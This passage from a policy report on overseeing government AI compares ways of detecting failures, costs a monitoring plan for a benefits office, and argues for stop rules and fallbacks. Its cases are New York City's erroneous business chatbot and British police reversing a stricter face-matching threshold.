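| Reading logs and test records | Cleared staff of an inspector general or GAO | Whether the records exist, and which faults remain unfixed |
| Recording casualties from local reports, images and interviews | Groups such as Airwars | Names, dates and places |

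The last of these can force an official answer. In a report required by Congress, the Pentagon accepted that two of its strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Airwars had already documented that bombing campaign strike by strike. The Pentagon could admit this without revealing anything about its software. But journalists obtained the report through a leak before it was available online, and other findings have taken much longer to become public. The Intercept (2023) was the first to publish a Pentagon investigation of a 2018 strike in Somalia that killed a woman and a child.

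A military may reasonably worry that an enemy could exploit published failures. But an overall error rate reveals very little, and the military can describe specific weaknesses only to the cleared members of a congressional committee until it has fixed them.

The greater difficulty is that the organisation being examined decides what is secret. CNN's sources said the Pentagon and Central Command had used classification powers to keep even basic planning details from other parts of the military. The defense secretary can also stop an inspector general's audit on national security grounds. Congress could limit this discretion by giving cleared testers and GAO staff a standing right to see the logs, and by setting a deadline for the Pentagon to publish an unclassified summary of every investigation into civilian deaths.

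## Choosing a combination of checks and acting on the results

Each kind of check misses some failures, so an institution has to run several at once. An inventory and a written objective detect no failures by themselves, but the other checks depend on them.

| Check | Common errors | Rare, severe errors | Hidden objectives | Harm to people who do not complain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with a control group | Yes | Rarely; too few cases | No | Yes |
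| Random sample | Yes | Rarely; too few cases | No | Yes |
| Complaints and appeals | Only those people notice and contest | Sometimes | No | No |
| Red team | Some | Those the team thinks of | Open ones | Some |
| Covert test cases | Some | Those the testers think of | Rarely | Yes, if the invented client gives up where a real one would |
| Outside audit | Yes, with case data | Sometimes | Best chance, with the model's weights and training data | Yes, with case data |
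| Inspector general or audit office | Sometimes, but more often missing safeguards | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Incident investigation | No | Yes, one at a time | Rarely | Only if somebody else reports it |

The checks also differ in how easily the office that uses the system can block them.

| Check | Time to a result | Who should control it | How the deploying office can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
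| Pilot | 3 to 12 months | Researchers outside the programme | Roll the system out before the results arrive |
| Random sample | A month | Reviewers outside the programme | Leave out awkward cases, or show reviewers the AI's answer |
| Complaints and appeals | Days for new appeals, months or years for rulings | A tribunal or court | Settle the strongest cases, or treat each loss as a one-off |
| Red team | Weeks | A team outside the buying office | Pick easy cases, or score serious failures as minor |
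| Covert test cases | Weeks to months | Testers with legal authority | Warn the staff |
| Outside audit | Months | A body that both chooses and pays the auditor | Restrict access |
| Inspector general or audit office | 8 to 18 months | The inspector or the legislature | Keep no records, or accept the findings and delay |
| Incident investigation | Days to months | People outside the unit involved | Never order one, or classify the result |

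An agency that can run only one check should choose the random sample, because it measures common errors and includes people who never complain. Covert cases and an audit of the model cover much of what the sample misses. Appeals help explain what went wrong. Different people should control these checks, so that one reluctant manager cannot block them all.

### A year's plan for a benefits office

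Suppose a benefits office makes 200,000 decisions a year with the help of an AI tool and refuses a fifth of the claims. Before it had the tool, 10% of its refusals and 5% of its approvals were wrong. Rechecking a decision takes two hours. The office runs the pilot before the rollout and the other checks for the 12 months after it.

| Check | Amount | Staff hours | Review the tool if | Stop using it if |
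|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 4,000 claims with the tool and 4,000 without | 5,000 | The tool's group has 15 more wrongful refusals | It has 27 more |
| Monthly random sample | 120 refusals and 80 approvals; a second reviewer repeats one in ten | 5,280 | 20 refusals or 9 approvals are wrong in a month | 30 refusals are wrong in a month, or 20 in each of two months running |
| Covert cases | 8 types of household, 15 cases each | 720 | The office wrongly refuses or accuses any of them | The same type fails again after a fix |
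| Appeal tracking | About 720 appeals | 360 | 80 appeals arrive in a month, or 65% succeed in a quarter | A tribunal finds the method unlawful |
| Outside audit | The model, the case data and the workflow | 300, plus 1,500 for the auditors | Auditors find a serious fault | The office misses the deadline for fixing it, or the vendor withholds evidence |

The pilot can detect a rise in wrongful refusals from 2% to 3% of all claims. This requires about 3,820 claims in each group, according to the formula given earlier (7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.01²). To count wrongful refusals, reviewers need to recheck only the 1,600 or so refusals among the 8,000 claims. They also recheck 900 approvals to see whether wrongful approvals have risen.

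In the monthly sample, 12 of the 120 refusals would normally be wrong. That number would reach 20 by chance about once in five years. If a faulty update doubled the error rate, the chance of a review after the first month would be 85%, and the chance of a stop within two months would be 75%. If it tripled the error rate, the chance of a stop after one month would be 90%.

The plan would still miss some disasters. If 20 of the year's 40,000 refusals left someone destitute, the sample would have only about a 50% chance of including any of them, and a single case might look like an accident. The covert cases should therefore concentrate on the households that a wrong refusal would hurt most.

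The checks take a total of 13,160 hours in the first year, which is the work of about eight people, or four minutes per decision. Later years take 8,160 hours because they don't include a pilot. An office a tenth of the size would need samples almost as large and would spend about 40 minutes per decision, so small offices should share a tool and pool their samples.

### New York City's business chatbot

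A good plan for detecting failures does not ensure that anyone will correct them. In autumn 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about city rules. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it and published the results on 29 March 2024. The chatbot answered that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

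Readers then tried their own questions and also got wrong answers. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reported on 2 April that the city had left the chatbot running and added a warning not to treat its answers as legal advice. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems. The city improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would accept. THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes a recording about the city's approach to such projects, which treated concerns as something to work through but "not as a means to slow things down".

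The chatbot was still running when Adams left office. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that his successor, Zohran Mamdani, said in January 2026 that cutting it could help close a $12 billion budget gap. Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars, or about 0.004% of the gap. A member of his transition team had seen the newsrooms' reporting. By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down and posted on its page that the "beta test has ended".

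The city kept the chatbot online for 22 months after reporters exposed it, the same length of time that MiDAS ruled on fraud without human review. The chatbot's faults were public and anyone could reproduce them in minutes, but no rule required the city to act.

Auditors have also had limited success with the city. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that the city had poorly managed MyCity, the $100 million programme that included the chatbot. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the state comptroller found the city had only partially implemented recommendations on AI from 2023.

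### The British police's face-matching threshold

British police acted on evidence of a fault in their face-search software but reversed the correction a month later. Officers can submit a picture of an unknown suspect, for example from a security camera, and search about 19 million photos taken in police custody. The software scores how similar the faces are and can return only photos that score above a threshold. A lower threshold finds more of the right people but also more wrong ones, who may then become suspects.

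The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured this trade-off for the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. It used photos of 401 volunteers to search a database of about 180,000 images, which included a photo of the volunteer in some searches but not in others.

| Threshold | Right person returned, when in the database | Wrong person returned, when the right one is not | The same, for pictures of Black women | The same, for pictures of white women |
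|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

A Home Office minister told Parliament in a written answer that the laboratory shared draft findings on the bias in March 2024 and that ministers first heard of them that October (Jones, 2026, *Police*).

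The account of the threshold comes from police chiefs' documents that journalists obtained. According to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a stricter threshold. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month. According to the documents, the stricter threshold greatly reduced the bias but cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. A senior officer from the council confirmed and defended the reversal in a statement carried by DESIblitz, a British news site.

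The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell the journalists which threshold was in use. But the Home Office stated in *Summary* (2025), its account of the laboratory's test, that searches at the police's setting find the right person over 99% of the time when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

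The forces had a reasonable concern, since a missed match can leave a violent offender free, but they complained only about how many leads they had lost, not how many of those pointed to the right person. At about 25,000 searches a month, the stricter threshold would have removed roughly 10,500 leads. If police pictures were as clear as the laboratory's, a 14% match rate under the strict threshold would mean that only about 15% of searches were for somebody in the database. Nearly three quarters of the searches that had returned a match under the old threshold would then have returned only wrong people. But security footage is often blurred, which lowers the right person's score, so the change probably removed many good leads too. Following up a random sample of 300 lost leads would have given a much better estimate of how many were good.

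Outsiders could not press for an answer because they did not know about the problem. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (December 2025) says the data protection regulator had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. In response to the findings, the Home Office pointed to its existing safeguard, under which a trained user and an investigating officer both examine every match. It also bought a new algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

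The inspectors reported in November 2026, 32 months after the draft findings. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), they found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities and that the human safeguard sometimes failed. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on matches. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, a company that sells face-matching software, cites the inspectors' figure that 74% of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned a possible match. Unless this match rate and the earlier one count different searches, the police were getting matches even more often than before the brief change.

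Wilding and Boffey note that as of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people they questioned after a false match.

### Ways to force action

Institutions sometimes stop using a system without being forced to. Amsterdam ended its welfare pilot within months, and Essex Police paused its live facial recognition after finding risks of inaccuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). But an agency should not count on this, because the people who would have to stop a system are often those who chose it.

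A stop rule works best if the agency writes it before launch, when nobody yet has results to defend. The British police could have agreed to keep the stricter threshold unless a sample showed that most of the lost leads were correct. A complaint about the number of leads would then not have been enough to reverse it. A manager who can write a rule can usually rewrite it, so the agency should publish the rule and allow only somebody outside the programme to waive it, with published reasons. The rule should also require the agency to reopen decisions made since the last satisfactory sample, because stopping a tool does nothing for people it has already harmed.

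An expiry date ends permission to use the system on a fixed day unless somebody renews it. New York's chatbot stayed online by default. A one-year limit would have shut it down in autumn 2024 unless an official signed a renewal despite the published errors. But renewals can become a formality, so each one should require the latest error rates and a list of faults the agency has not fixed. An expiry date is also too slow for emergencies, which need a stop rule.

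A published deadline for replying to a finding costs almost nothing, but it is the weakest of these tools. An agency can agree to a recommendation and then choose a distant completion date, as the Department of Veterans Affairs did, or miss the date, as several US agencies did with the April 2026 deadline for high-impact AI. The deadline becomes much stronger if missing it suspends permission to use the system.

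Money gets managers' attention, and a search for savings finally ended the chatbot. But charging for one kind of error can encourage another, as the penalties for food-aid payment errors show. Suppose the benefits office above had to pay $500 for each wrongful refusal beyond its usual 4,000 a year. If wrongful refusals doubled, it would owe about $2 million, but the estimate from the sample could be off by roughly $400,000 in either direction. There would also need to be a charge for wrongful approvals, or the office could avoid paying by approving everyone. A fine may also come out of the budget for claimants' services, so withholding money from the vendor is often better.

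The strongest option is to let a regulator, court or senior official outside the programme order a pause. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promises an independent watchdog for police facial recognition. To have changed what happened in 2024, the watchdog would have needed to see test results when the police did and have the power to set the threshold itself. Recommendations alone may not be enough. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the ICO had to call on police forces to follow its advice after auditing them. The contract should also require the vendor to disable the system when the watchdog orders it.

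An outside body can also make bad decisions. It may be too quick to stop a useful tool because it does not have to deal with the backlog, or too timid if the government appoints its head. A government can also weaken it by cutting its staff, as the Pentagon did to its weapons-testing office. The stop rule and the expiry date should therefore take effect automatically, without the outside body having to act. It should decide only whether to grant an exception or stop the system sooner.

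### When stopping would hurt claimants

The best argument against stopping a faulty tool is that the people who used to do the work may have gone. Suppose the tool cuts the time for each decision from 60 minutes to 45, and the benefits office has reduced its staff from 125 to 94. Without the tool, those 94 people can make only 12,500 decisions a month, while almost 16,700 claims arrive. After three months, 12,500 claims would be waiting, nearly 10,000 of them from eligible people, and a new claimant would wait about a month. If the tool had doubled the rate of wrongful refusals, the pause would have prevented about 1,000 wrongful refusals. It isn't obvious which harm is worse, because a delay eventually ends and a wrongful refusal may never be corrected, but a family can lose its home after a month without income.

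The office can often avoid this choice by stopping only the harmful use. Michigan ended automatic fraud rulings in 2015 but kept using the rest of MiDAS. The benefits office could keep using the tool for claims the tool would approve and send the others to officials who work without it. That would take about six more people, compared with 31 for a full stop. The office should mix in an equal number of claims the tool would approve, since otherwise the officials would know it had recommended refusing every claim they saw. This would raise the number of extra people to about 12.

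The agency needs to have those 12 people on staff before anything goes wrong. Keeping them would take about 19,200 of the 50,000 hours that the tool saves each year, so an agency should count those hours when it decides whether the tool is worth buying. The plan's regular checks would occupy about four of the 12. Rechecking the monthly sample keeps people in practice because they decide claims without the AI. The rest could work through old cases or help in busy offices.

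The agency also has to test whether the fallback works. Twice a year it could switch the tool off in one office for a week without warning, then count the decisions and recheck a sample. Staff who need 60 minutes per claim instead of 45 should manage about three quarters of their usual output. If they manage only half, they have lost skills or cannot reach the files without the vendor's software, and the agency should fix that before renewing the tool. During a real stop, it could make provisional payments to people who have waited more than two weeks, although some would turn out to be ineligible.

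Gikay (2026), responding to the Home Office's consultation on facial recognition, raises a different objection, that bans and moratoria prevent the collection of evidence needed to design good safeguards. This is a sound argument against switching a system off completely. But an agency can return the system to shadow mode and have reviewers compare its answers with the officials' decisions. The agency can then set the results that would justify turning it back on.

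Not every system needs a fallback of this kind. When New York took its chatbot down, it directed visitors to the city's website, where they could look up the rules themselves.
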